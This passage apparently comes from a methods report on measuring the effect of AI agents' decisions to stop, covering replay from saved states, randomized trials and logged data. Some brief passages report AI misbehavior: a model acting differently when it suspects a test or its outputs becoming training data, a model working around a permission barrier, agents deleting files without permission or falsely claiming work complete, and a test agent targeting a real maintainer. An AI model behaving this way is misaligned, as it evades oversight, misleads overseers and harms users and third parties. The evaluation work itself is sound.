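The restored copies differed from the live run because they restarted the sequence of random numbers. A computer usually takes its random numbers from a long, fixed sequence that depends on a starting value, the seed. If the live run had used 50 numbers by the time of the decision, it would continue with number 51. The copies had the right seed but started again at number 1, so they all met the same tool failures, which were not the ones the live run met. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also restored the position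 in the sequence, the differences disappeared.

The right check is therefore to restore a state, change nothing, and compare the continuation with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating every recorded action from the start. Checking that several restored copies agree with one another is not enough. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't set a seed, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states. A tester who noticed this might set the same seed for every copy, see them all agree, and wrongly conclude that the replay matched the original.

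The final graded result was the same in every comparison, so a tester who looked only at outcomes would not have noticed anything wrong. This is only partly reassuring, because the script only retried each failed tool, up to ten times. A language model might change its plan after a failure, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether that happens.

Li and colleagues reduce the problem by leaving out unpredictable tasks. For each programming task, they ran a known correct solution three times, changing the seed and the order of the tests each time, and kept the task only if the test results were identical. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one collection and 9.4% from another. Results often vary between runs because tests depend on the time, the network or the order in which parallel processes finish.

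Three runs will still miss a lot of randomness, because a test that fails at random 10% of the time gives three identical results 73% of the time. Running more continuations in the actual experiment doesn't help either, because averaging doesn't remove a systematic error in the replay, as Li and colleagues point out. If every restored copy is missing a backup that existed in the live run, the deletion will look more dangerous than it was in every branch where A goes ahead.

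### Exact and distributional replay

In *exact* replay, the continuation matches the live run step for step if the choice and the random numbers are the same. *Distributional* replay only requires each outcome to be as likely from the restored state as from the original.

Distributional replay is enough to estimate that stopping lowers the chance of an outage by 30 percentage points. Claiming that A's stop prevented an outage *on this occasion* requires exact replay, because the claim depends on whether the later check would have missed this particular deletion.

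Exact replay may be impossible if the agent's model runs on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated requests to such a model with the same seed. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. Four is a very small sample, and the provider may have ignored the seed. On a system they controlled, all 34 repeated calls matched exactly. Anyone who needs exact replay should test it on the system they plan to use.

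To check distributional replay, the company can restore each of the 80 states once and let A choose again. A stopped at 72 of them in the live runs, so it should stop at about 72 in the replays. With 80 states, a difference of up to about seven could easily be due to chance. The company should decide in advance how large a difference it will accept.

This check has to include all 80 states. If it included only the 72 where A stopped, A would probably stop less often in the replays even if the replays were perfect, because some of the original stops happened by chance. If A has a 90% chance of stopping at each state, it will stop at only about 65 of the 72 the second time.

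Whichever form it uses, the company can reduce noise by using the same random numbers in each branch, as Meng and colleagues do. Suppose A and B both delete the database. If the same random draw determines whether the later check catches the deletion in both branches, the branches won't differ just because one agent was luckier.

Testers seldom measure how well their replays match the original run. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, several earlier methods for explaining agents' failures restore or rebuild a state and continue from it, but none reports a measured rate of agreement with the original run. In one of these, Min and colleagues rebuilt 590 states in AppWorld by repeating recorded actions. They checked that both branches used the same list of actions, but not that the branches reached the same state.

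### When stopping sooner would have paid

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used replay to test whether agents should stop searching sooner when their search tool has failed. The agents had up to eight actions to answer questions that required two facts from different passages. On some questions, every search returned an unrelated passage.

After each search, Zhang and colleagues copied the conversation and asked the agent in the copy whether the result was useful. The question never appeared in the original conversation, so it couldn't influence what the agent did next. When the tool was failing, the agents called its results useless 97–100% of the time, but most of them kept searching. After five useless results in a row, Qwen3-8B answered only 1 of 292 questions.

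To test whether continuing to search reduced accuracy, Zhang and colleagues returned to the same history and made the agent answer immediately. Three small models were then correct 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% when they continued searching, so stopping at least doubled their chance of success. Zhang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, which makes it weaker evidence than their pre-registered tests.

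When a software rule forced Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer after five useless results, the model answered 114 of 284 questions correctly. Without the rule, it answered only one of those questions. These figures come from two separate runs on the same questions rather than two branches from one saved state, but the difference is far too large to be chance.

The benefit of stopping depended on how the test simulated failures. Some of the broken search tools recovered, but never after more than three bad results, so a tool that had returned five would not recover. When Zhang and colleagues tested later recoveries, the rule could make an agent give up just before the tool started working again. A company that wants to use such a rule needs to know how long its tools usually take to recover.

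Zhang and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chances of success if they answered immediately and if they continued. When the tool was failing, Qwen3-8B overestimated the value of continuing, and Qwen2.5-7B overestimated the value of answering. Llama-3.1-8B underestimated the value of answering. Asking an agent what would have happened is therefore a poor substitute for running the other branch.

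### Predicting the other branch from a transcript

Instead of replaying a decision, researchers can give the record of a run to a person or another model and ask what would have happened after a different choice. This takes fewer resources and is already common in research on why agents fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a method called AgentLocate, which defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome. A language model looks for that step by reasoning about the record, without anyone rerunning the agent. However, a reader who can see what came before a failure still can't see whether it caused the failure.

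Karvonen, Ong and colleagues tested predictions of this kind in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (2026), a study for Anthropic. They built a system called CHIVE that looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses, edits the prompt to find the cause, and measures how often the behavior then occurs. For example, a model made a coding mistake, apparently because the parameter names were misleading. CHIVE could test this by changing the names and running the model again.

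Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that a particular edit would change the behavior. In some tests, it could also use a tool that interprets the target model's internal activity. Karvonen and colleagues tried three such tools, and none improved on predictions from the transcript alone. The tools' output usually described both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never described whether the feature caused the behavior.

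Some claims developers make about their models depend on this kind of reasoning. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a report that a model thought its workaround for a permission barrier was legitimate. That is reassuring only if the model would have respected the barrier had it thought the workaround was not legitimate. They recommend treating such a claim as only suggestive unless someone has tested it by changing the prompt or the model's internal activity.

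These results only partly apply to agents that stop. Most of the behaviors were simple, such as coding mistakes or odd choices in a story, and the tools may work better on more sophisticated ones. The predictions also covered only what the model would do, not what would happen afterwards. To predict whether a deletion would cause an outage, the reader must also know how the later check would respond, which A's transcript may not show.

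Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on the results of these experiments, and both became substantially better at predicting how edits would change their own behavior. The models also improved on a type of test that was not in the training data, in which a hint in the prompt may have influenced the answer.

The company can combine predictions with a smaller number of replays. Meng and colleagues predict the effect of every decision, then use chance to choose which ones to replay. Let d be the predicted effect, D the effect measured by replay, q the probability of replaying that decision, and R either 1 if it was replayed or 0 if it was not. The corrected estimate is

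d + (R ÷ q) × (D − d).

Suppose the company predicts the effect of stopping at each of the 80 states and gives each state a one-in-five chance of replay. The predictions average 20 points, and the random draw selects 16 states. At those 16 states, the measured effect averages 10 points more than the prediction, so the corrected average for all 80 states is 30 points. This method is right on average even if the predictions are poor, as long as the company finalizes them before it sees the replay results. Better predictions make the estimate more precise.

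Meng and colleagues tested the correction on 2,000 decisions in an environment small enough to work out every possible future. The typical error of the predictions was 0.116, on a scale where a completely successful answer scores 1. Correcting the predictions with replays reduced the error to 0.067 when the method favored decisions that mattered most for training, and to 0.065 when every decision was equally likely to be replayed. A company that wants to estimate an average effect can therefore choose which decisions to replay at random.

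## Assigning agents to cases at random

In a replay or a paired test, the testers have to assume in advance how everyone else will behave. For example, they must guess whether an engineer whose change is refused will make it by hand, and whether the later check will catch 70% of the hazards. A randomized trial avoids this guesswork because the company puts both agents into service, randomly assigns each change to one of them, and counts the outages that follow.

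### What live use adds

Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models offline on 735 dangerous requests, running each request five times per model. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, the models complied in about 15% of runs on average, but the figure rose to 28.8% when the same request got five tries. The harm these models would do in real use therefore depends partly on how often users try again after a refusal, which a test without live users can't measure.

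A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. If an agent is more careful when it suspects a test, its measured stop rate will be too high, and running the test more often won't correct the error. In standard tests of Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the evaluation organization Apollo Research found that the model sometimes reasoned about how its actions might become training data, and let this influence what it did. This is not quite the same as recognizing a test, and the blogger thezvi, in *Misaligned!*, quotes Apollo Research as seeing it in only one or two runs per thousand.

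*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examines 8,600 transcripts of real coding work. In records of real use, users or a triage rule usually choose which agent gets which job, so comparisons between agents can be unfair. A randomized trial also uses real jobs but assigns them to agents at random, which makes the comparison fair.

### Choosing what to assign

The company could draw lots for each change, each engineer, each team or each day.

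| Unit | Advantage | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Gives the most units, so chance differences are smallest | An engineer refused by A can resubmit the change and get B |
| Engineer | Each engineer deals with only one agent | Engineers on a team may swap changes or warn one another |
| Team | Keeps most of these contacts within one group | There may be too few teams for chance to balance |
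| Day or week | Everyone uses the same agent at the same time | Work that A held up on Monday may still be waiting on Tuesday |

Assigning agents by engineer or team requires more data, because changes from the same engineer or team tend to turn out alike. The formula for repeated runs applies here. If each engineer makes 20 changes and the correlation between their outcomes is 0.05, the company needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many changes as it would by assigning each change separately.

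If the company does assign single changes, it should record each change's first assignment and send any resubmission to the same agent.

### Arms, blinding and the final count

The groups in a trial are called *arms*. With only A and B, the company can learn which agent is better, but not whether either is better than no agent. Adding a no-agent arm lets the company learn this too, but leaves fewer changes in each arm.

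*Blinding* means hiding who got which agent. Engineers who know they have the weaker agent may check its work more carefully, which would make that agent look better than it is. If the company plans to tell its engineers which agent they are using anyway, an unblinded trial may better predict the result of deployment. Either way, whoever decides whether an incident counts as an outage shouldn't know which agent handled the change.

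The company should write down the outcome, the length of the trial and the method of analysis before it begins. Otherwise it could look at outages, near misses, delays and complaints, and report whichever favors A.

The company should also count each change in the arm it was randomly assigned to, even if the assigned agent never handled it. Statisticians call this *intention-to-treat* analysis. Suppose that, out of every 1,000 changes assigned to A, engineers bypass the agent for 50 urgent ones, and 10 of those are hazardous. The later check misses 3 of the 10. A handles the other 90 hazardous changes and lets 9 through, of which the check misses 2.7. If the company counted only the changes that A handled, A would have 2.7 outages to B's 6. If it counted every change assigned to A, the total would be 5.7. The company would get 5.7 outages if it put A into service, because its engineers would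 bypass A then too.

### Four markets at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small trial of whole agents that the company ran in December 2025. The 69 participants were Anthropic employees who wanted to buy and sell personal belongings. Each got $100 to spend, and Claude interviewed each one about what they were offering, what they wanted and how they liked to negotiate. Agents then did all the trading on Slack without consulting the people they represented.

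Anthropic ran four copies of the market at the same time, with the same people and belongings. In two of them, everyone's agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Only one of the all-Opus markets was real. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met to exchange the goods.

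The comparison between the models comes from the mixed markets. The price estimates in the table also use data from the all-Opus markets to get a better idea of what each item was worth.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that an item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when selling | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
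| Price when buying | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

The price effects are fairly large relative to the median sale price of $12. In one case, a seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

The estimate for deals compares each person's results in the two mixed markets, so it doesn't depend on who owned the most attractive things. The estimates for prices are less reliable because the assignment of Opus was random, but who traded with whom and which items sold were not. Anthropic acknowledges that the price estimates may be too high if Opus agents found better opportunities.

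Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They ranked their results from all four markets before learning which models had represented them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. They rated the fairness of individual deals almost identically, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is neutral. The ranking is weak evidence, however, because at least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer the same model's result for the difference to be statistically significant. Even if 70% of people preferred what Opus got them, a test of this size would fail to detect it about half the time.

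A company that relied on satisfaction scores could therefore overlook a real disadvantage. The trial detected one because it also recorded deals and prices.

### When one arm affects the other

In Project Deal, a change in price only moves money between the buyer and the seller, so the results don't imply that everyone would be better off with Opus. When an Opus agent sells a bike for $27 more, the buyer pays $27 more. If the two price estimates simply add up, replacing Haiku with Opus on both sides of a deal raises the price by $2.68 − $2.45 = $0.23.

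This is interference, because each person's outcome depends on other people's agents as well as their own. A single Y(Opus) is no longer enough, so we also have to say what everyone else has:

effect in a mixed market = E[Y(Opus, others mixed) − Y(Haiku, others mixed)]
effect of upgrading everyone = E[Y(Opus, others Opus) − Y(Haiku, others Haiku)]

Anthropic's trial estimates the first effect. It can't estimate the second, because there was no all-Haiku market.

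Some of the extra deals may also have come at other people's expense, since an agent that buys a bike prevents anyone else from buying it. If the two extra deals per Opus user had all added to the total, an all-Opus market would have had about 36 more deals than a mixed one (2.07 for each of the 34 or 35 people who would otherwise have had Haiku, divided by two because each deal involves two people). The real market, which was all-Opus, had 186 deals, while the other three averaged 199. This is weak evidence because one of those three was also all-Opus, but it doesn't suggest that giving everyone Opus greatly increased trade.

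The server trial could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the people who run the later check also review the changes that the agents stop. A stops more changes than B, so the reviewers are busier and miss more hazards when A handles more of the work. They miss 30% of hazards when B handles every change, 40% when the agents share the work, and 50% when A handles every change.

| | Outages per 1,000 changes with A | Outages per 1,000 changes with B |
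|---|---|---|
| Trial, with each agent handling half | 4 | 8 |
| One agent handles everything | 5 | 6 |

The trial suggests that A prevents 4 outages per 1,000 changes, but switching the whole company from B to A would prevent only 1. Because both arms share reviewers, A's stops harm B's results as well as its own. Assigning each whole team to one agent would solve this if each team had its own reviewers. Otherwise, the company could assign whole weeks to each agent, leaving enough time between them for the queue to clear.

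### A sales agent on 100 websites

*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) is the largest of the recent trials and one of the hardest to trust. It tested Javo, an AI sales agent, on 100 commercial websites from May to September 2026. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, so he stands to gain from a good result. Many of the sites came through his network of clients and agencies. He does not claim that the trial had independent statistical review, study registration or external ethics approval.

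The trial assigned 14.8 million visitors at random to no agent, Javo, or an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The two agents had the same chat window, tools and limits on what they could offer. Returning visitors stayed in the same arm. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's usual human chat staff instead.

| Comparison | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Javo with no agent | Revenue per visitor | +10.0% | +5.1 to +14.9 |
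| Javo with GPT-5.2 | Revenue per visitor | +16.9% | +11.2 to +22.6 |
| Javo with GPT-5.2 | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +21.6% | +16.9 to +26.3 |
| Javo with human staff | Share of chatting visitors who bought, booked or became a sales lead | +0.5% | −5.0 to +6.0 |

Much of the design is worth copying. Before the trial, Tannenbaum ran the assignment system for two months without any agent, to check that the system itself didn't produce differences. The revenue figures include visitors who never opened the chat. He also explains why he can compare the two AI arms using only the visitors who chatted, although selecting cases by what happened after assignment usually biases a comparison. A visitor sends the first message before either model has produced any text, so the model can't influence who chats. The shares who chatted were almost identical in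 the two arms, at 8.07% and 8.06%.

The results are harder to accept, because if Javo earned 10.0% more than no agent and 16.9% more than GPT-5.2, then the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent (1.100 ÷ 1.169 = 0.94). A chat window could conceivably put customers off, but every comparison in the paper involves Javo, so Tannenbaum never discusses how GPT-5.2 compares with no agent.

The two comparisons with GPT-5.2 are also hard to reconcile. Visitors who didn't chat saw the same thing in both AI arms, so the whole difference in revenue must come from the 8% who did. If Javo raised their purchases by 21.6% and the average order stayed the same size, those visitors would need to account for 78% of all revenue to raise the total by 16.9%. Larger orders could explain part of the gap, but the plan had predicted that total revenue would rise by only 1% to 4%.

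The plan and the results also differ on the comparison with human staff. In the plan, Javo counts as no worse than the staff if the interval stays above −10%, but the results use −7%. The lower end of the interval is −5%, so Javo passes either way. Public registration would have let readers see which margin came first.

Interference is also possible here, because once one agent sells a hotel room, visitors in the other arms can't book it. Tannenbaum planned to repeat the analysis without dates when a site sold out, but acknowledges that this doesn't completely remove the problem.

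### Customer service at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, which employs one of the researchers. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer-service workers to work with or without an AI agent. The 302 workers with the agent supervised it as it handled a small class of standardized chats, and continued to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 worked without it.

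In chats that the agent was allowed to handle, average duration fell by 16.8%, but customers' ratings fell by 0.412 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely as before to contact the company again about the same problem. The agent is two years old, so these figures are weak evidence of what a current one would do.

Chats that the agent never touched also became 1.8% shorter, and their ratings rose by 0.091 points. Wang and colleagues attribute this to workers having more attention for these chats, and activity logs support the explanation, since workers switched away from them less often. If Alibaba had randomly assigned individual chats instead of workers, some of this benefit would have gone to the comparison group and made the agent look worse. Across all chats, duration fell by 3.2% and ratings didn't change significantly.

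The study also contains some evidence about stops, because 65% of the 11,069 chats the agent began passed to the supervising worker. When a monitoring program transferred a chat because the problem was beyond the agent's ability, customers rated it about as highly as similar chats that a person had handled from the start. Ratings were 0.928 points lower when the program transferred a chat because the customer was frustrated.

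However, the chats weren't transferred at random. Wang and colleagues used 12 characteristics to match each transferred chat to a similar chat from a worker without the agent. The frustrated group contains only chats that had already gone badly, but its matches weren't selected that way, so some of the 0.928 points may reflect the selection. A trial that randomly assigns workers can't show what would have happened if the agent had handed over a particular chat sooner.

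### Agent Arena's continuous trial

Arena runs an ongoing trial on its website, where people use agents for coding, research and other work. It randomly chooses the agent's configuration for each session. The version it launched in June varied only the main model, but Arena plans to vary tools, prompts and other components too (Arena, 2026). The site handled 128,244 sessions in one week.

Arena's comparator is unusual because it is typically a random draw from all the models on the site. A model's measured effect can therefore fall when Arena adds better models, even if the model hasn't changed. Recent sessions also count for more than old ones.

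At launch, Arena scored agents on five outcomes: whether the user marked the task a success, whether praise outnumbered complaints, whether the agent fixed mistakes the user pointed out, how quickly it recovered from failed commands, and whether it called tools that don't exist. The first two depend on users noticing what went wrong, which participants in Project Deal often didn't. Arena updated these measures in November 2026.

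The third outcome covers only sessions in which the user corrected the agent, so it has the same weakness as a stop rate that covers only the hazards an agent reached. If one model makes a few difficult mistakes and another makes the same ones plus many trivial ones, the second will fix a larger share of its mistakes and look better, even though Arena draws the models at random.

### From whole agents to harm averted

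The trials at Anthropic, Alibaba and Arena and on the 100 websites all compare whole agents. An agent that makes wiser decisions about when to stop may also write better or work faster, and a difference in outcomes reflects all of these. To isolate the effect of its decisions about when to stop, the company would have to randomize within an episode. These trials also measure prices, sales, ratings and completed work rather than harm prevented.

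Arena's Alignment Index, published in October 2026, comes closer to measuring harm. Arena compared 27 models using 90,000 real sessions and found failures such as deleting files without permission. The index covers unauthorized actions, false attribution and deceptive claims that work is complete (Arena, *Product Changelog*, 2026). If the models were assigned to those sessions at random, as they are in Agent Arena, the index would support a randomized comparison of how often agents misbehave. It would still count a deleted file the same way whether the user had a backup or lost a month's work.

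A trial that measures harm averted would need to follow every case, including the refused ones, until any damage had time to appear. The company can do this by linking its outage reports to the list of changes assigned to each agent, without anyone having to decide whether an agent was right to stop.

### How many changes the trial needs

The main obstacle is that serious harm is rare. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of changes that end in an outage with each agent. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each arm needs about

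n = 7.85 × [p_A × (1 − p_A) + p_B × (1 − p_B)] ÷ (p_A − p_B)²

changes. The 7.85 comes from the chosen 80% and 5%. With 3 outages per 1,000 changes for A and 6 for B, n is about 7,800 per arm, or 15,600 altogether. At 1,000 changes a month, the trial would take almost 16 months.

| What the trial compares | Rates per 1,000 changes | Changes needed per arm |
|---|---|---|
| Outages, A with an agent that never stops | 3 and 30 | 350 |
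| Hazardous changes that go ahead, A with B | 10 and 20 | 2,300 |
| Outages, A with B | 3 and 6 | 7,800 |
| Outages, A with B, assigning engineers who make 20 changes each | 3 and 6 | 15,200 |

A company may be tempted to run the first comparison because it is by far the easiest, even if nobody would consider using an agent that never stops.

Counting the hazardous changes that go ahead takes less time than counting outages because hazardous changes are more common. Someone has to identify the hazards without knowing which agent handled each change, and the method assumes that the later check works equally well on the changes each agent lets through. Running both agents offline on the same changes needs fewer cases still, but leaves out the real users and the real check.

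Restricting the trial to risky changes doesn't help as much as one might hope. Suppose the company uses its triage rule to pick out the riskier half, which contains 90 of the 100 hazards, and draws lots only for those. It then needs about 4,300 changes per arm instead of 7,800. But only half of all changes qualify, so it has to wait for about 17,300 changes to pass through triage, which takes longer than the original trial. The delay comes from waiting for enough outages, and leaving out the safer changes doesn't make outages happen any sooner. (The restriction would make sense if tracking each change were expensive.)

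A small trial with no outages can make an agent look safer than it is. If an agent handles n changes without an outage, the upper 95% confidence limit on its true outage rate is about 3 ÷ n. After 500 changes without an outage, that limit is 6 per 1,000, which is B's rate, so the company couldn't yet rule out that A is no better than B.

### Ethics and stopping early

Giving some changes to a weaker agent can cause outages that the stronger agent would have prevented. This is easiest to justify when the company doesn't know which agent is better overall, or when the weaker agent is already in use, so that nobody in its arm faces more risk than usual. The company should keep the later check and its backups in both arms, even though removing safeguards would give it more outages to count.

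The people who bear the risk often have not agreed to take part. Anthropic's employees volunteered to let agents trade for them, but learned about the different models only afterwards. Goods were exchanged according to the deals made in an all-Opus market, so nobody lost money by having Haiku. The owners of the 100 websites gave written consent, while visitors were covered only by privacy notices and consent banners. In the server example, the company's engineers might agree to a trial, but its customers would suffer the outages. Even a test outside normal service can affect strangers. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, an agent in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute targeted a real software maintainer, who rejected its code.

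The company also needs a rule for ending the trial early. If it tests for a difference five times at equal intervals and stops as soon as one test is significant at the 5% level, it has about a 14% chance of declaring a difference between two identical agents. A common solution is to test only halfway through and at the end, requiring a p-value below about 0.005 at the first test and 0.048 at the second. A trial that stops early for a large difference will still tend to overestimate it, because stopping is more likely when chance has inflated the difference.

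A safety limit can work separately from the main comparison. Tannenbaum did not look at the revenue results until the end, but checked each site weekly for complaints and unauthorized offers, using a statistical method that allows repeated looks. The limit on unauthorized discounts led to pauses at two sites, for a total of five site-days. Both sites stayed in the analysis in their assigned arms.

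### When the model is replaced

An agent's model may be out of date before a long trial ends. Project Deal used Opus 4.5 in December 2025, and by October 2026 Arena was ranking Opus 5.5. If the company replaces A with a new agent, C, after its 16-month trial, it needs to know how much of the result applies to C.

Chen and Oberst (2025), in *Just Trial Once*, study this problem for tools that advise people, such as programs that alert doctors to patients at risk. They look for cases where the new model makes the same choice as a model from the trial, because the trial shows what that choice leads to in those cases. If no model in the trial made the new model's choice on similar cases, there is no evidence about the result, and the analysis has to allow for both the best and the worst possible outcome.

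In one example, a hospital has tested a program that alerts doctors when a patient's risk score is above a threshold, with a control arm that got no alerts. A new version with a higher threshold would send alerts only for patients whose scores also triggered them in the trial, so the trial provides useful evidence about it. A version with a lower threshold would also send alerts for patients whose scores never triggered them in the trial, and no amount of data from that trial can show whether those additional alerts help.

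The company could apply the same logic by running A, B and C offline on the changes recorded during the trial. Suppose that per 1,000 changes, C lets 8 hazards through, compared with 10 for A. At least one of A and B also let 3 of those 8 through, so the company can apply the trial's 30% outage rate to them and expect 0.9 outages. Both A and B stopped the other 5, so the trial data don't cover what happens when changes like these go ahead, and they could cause anywhere from 0 to 5 outages. C's total is then between 0.9 and 5.9, a range that includes A's 3 outages. The company therefore can't tell from the old trial whether C prevents more outages than A, even though C stops more hazards. The company should look at those 5 changes first, for instance by replaying them in a sandbox.

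The same choice can have different effects depending on which model makes it, because people learn how much to trust each model. Doctors may ignore an alert from a program that often raises false alarms. Chen and Oberst therefore assume that, for any given choice, a more accurate model leads to outcomes at least as good as a less accurate one would. They also assume that when a model does nothing, people act as they would without it.

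The first assumption seems less safe for agents that act on their own. Engineers who trust a very reliable agent may stop checking the changes it makes, so the few hazards it lets through cause more outages than before. The company can test for this in a trial of two agents with different accuracy, by comparing outages between the two arms for the changes on which A and B make the same choice. If the more accurate agent's arm clearly has more of these outages, the assumption is false. Chen and Oberst recommend including several models in a trial partly for this reason, and partly because it raises the chance that one of them has already made the choice a future model will make.

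The company could also keep the trial going, as Arena does, and add C to the draw when it arrives. It should then compare C only with changes that A or B handled during the same months, because the servers, the engineers and the later check will all have changed since the trial began.

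## Randomising single decisions and using logs

To measure what A's stops contribute, the company has to vary single decisions while A does the rest of the work as usual.

### The missing half of the record

When A goes ahead with a change, the company soon learns whether an outage follows. After 1,000 changes, it has outcomes for the 865 that A let through, but it doesn't know what the 135 that A stopped would have caused.

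Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*, because the decision determines which outcomes people can see. Companies that block payments have had this problem for years. The payment processor Stripe warns in its documentation that merchants can't know which blocked charges would have turned out to be fraudulent. A Stripe speaker at PyData, a programming conference, added that if the company trained its models only on the charges it had let through, the training data would contain too little fraud, and new models would lose the ability to detect it.

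Kreditech, a German lender, solved the problem by giving 1,967 customers loans without scoring them first. In the data used in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), these customers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those who had passed the scoring. Kreditech normally accepted 69% of applicants. If the unscored customers were a typical mix of applicants, those it would have rejected defaulted about 3.2 times as often as those it would have accepted.

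### Releasing a random share of stops

The company can do something similar with A's stops by having the software make each stopped change anyway with a known probability. If it releases one in five, 27 of the 135 stopped changes go ahead. If 5 of those cause an outage, the estimated share of stops that averted an outage is 5 ÷ 27, or 19%, which is close to the true 20%. But the 95% interval runs from about 6% to 38%, so A's 135 stops could have averted from 9 to 51 outages.

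The company would need to release about 250 stopped changes to get within 5 percentage points of the true share. At 1,000 changes a month, this would take nine months and cause about 50 outages. Random release therefore makes sense only where a mistake does little harm. The company could restrict it to changes that it can undo within minutes, or apply released changes only to a single server that handles a small part of the traffic.

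The result then applies only to the kinds of change that the company was willing to release. If A's most valuable stops involve irreversible deletions, the company still has to study those in a sandbox, where it can run both choices from one saved state. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used this method to test whether agents should refresh outdated information. A live release shows only one outcome per change, but it includes the real engineers and later check.

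A third of A's stops are wrong, so about 9 of the 27 releases also have the benefit of letting through harmless work that A would have delayed. In *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, Manapat recommends deliberate randomness for models that block payments, partly because it produces unbiased data for training the next model.

The software should draw lots before anyone hears that A has refused. Otherwise an engineer might withdraw the change or watch it more closely. The company should also track what happens after the 108 stops that it did not release. If engineers make some of those changes by hand and cause 4 outages, a stop lowers the outage rate from 5 in 27 to 4 in 108, a drop of about 15 percentage points instead of 19.

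### A coin toss at every tool call

Longer jobs contain many decision points, and testers can draw lots at each one. Sawarni and colleagues did this to find out when it helps to review an agent's tool calls. One of their experiments used τ-bench's retail tasks, and each run went as follows:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, and the software holds it.
2. A random draw with equal chances decides whether the call runs directly or goes to a reviewer.
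3. The reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, reads the store's rules and the conversation but can't query the database. It approves the call, replaces it, or suggests a question for the customer.
4. The agent continues, and its next proposal gets a new draw.
5. At the end, an automatic check records whether the task succeeded.

Sawarni and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-5 nano ten times on each of 228 tasks. Each run contained several small experiments, so the same data provide evidence about many kinds of call. Reviewing the agent's order cancellations and item changes raised its success rate, but the effect of reviewing payment changes was unclear.

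### Three effects from the same runs

Sawarni and colleagues estimate three effects, which differ in what happens at the other decision points.

| Effect | Example | What the estimate assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One review, with later reviews random | Review this cancellation, then keep drawing lots | Reviews assigned at random with known probabilities, and runs that don't affect one another |
| One review, with no later reviews | Review this cancellation, then run every later call directly | The same, plus a correct model of how the effect of a review varies |
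| A whole review policy | Review every cancellation and nothing else, compared with never reviewing | The same, plus a correct model of how the effect of a review varies |

The effect of a review is easiest to estimate when later reviews are left random, because every run already follows that pattern. It is essentially the success rate after reviewed cancellations minus the success rate after unreviewed ones. Sawarni and colleagues make the estimate more precise by predicting each run's outcome. Poor predictions don't bias the estimate, as with Meng and colleagues' replays.

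Very few runs follow the other two patterns. If ten more calls come after the cancellation, only about one run in a thousand will have no later review. Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a *structural nested mean model* to estimate how much each later review changed the outcome, and subtract that amount. Their model for the retail tasks describes each decision by 24 features, such as which tool the agent proposed and whether an earlier call had failed. It assumes the effect of a review is a weighted sum of these features, with different weights at four stages of the job. If that assumption is wrong, the confidence intervals may miss the true effect more often than they should.

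To estimate the success rate under a whole policy, they correct the outcome of each run wherever the policy would have done something different. Imagine a successful run in which the draw chose a review for an address lookup but not for a cancellation. A policy of reviewing only cancellations would have done the opposite both times. If the model puts the effect of a review at 2 percentage points for the lookup and 10 for the cancellation, the corrected outcome is

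1 − 0.02 + 0.10 = 1.08.

The average of these corrected outcomes over all runs estimates the policy's success rate, although a value of 108% is meaningless as a success rate for one run. Subtracting the same kind of estimate for never reviewing gives the policy's estimated gain.

### Checking the model against direct runs

To test the model, Sawarni and colleagues also ran nine review policies directly, 456 times each. Both methods gave a positive estimated gain for all nine policies. The direct estimate fell inside the model's 95% interval for eight policies, and the two methods' intervals overlapped for all nine. The direct method took more than 4,100 runs. The model used the same 2,280 runs for every policy and could evaluate a tenth without new runs.

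This is encouraging, but the test was fairly lenient. With 456 runs per policy, chance can move a direct estimate of the gain by about 6 points either way, so the comparison could easily miss a moderate error in the model. The nine results are also not independent, because all the model's estimates come from the same runs.

Estimating effects for many kinds of call also makes chance findings more likely. In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, Sawarni and colleagues estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of tool calls. Reviewing all calls for time and calculations raised GPT-5 nano's score by 1.8 points, with an interval that included zero. Reviewing only the calls that construct a timestamp raised it by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). But even if reviews had no effect, two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance, on average. Sawarni and colleagues suggest using such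 results to choose which calls to target in a separate trial.

### From reviews to stops

These experiments measure the value of reviewing an agent's choices, not the value of the agent's own stops. The reviewer approves some calls unchanged, so the effect of a review is an average over approvals, replacements and questions. To study stops, the company has to change what the random draw decides.

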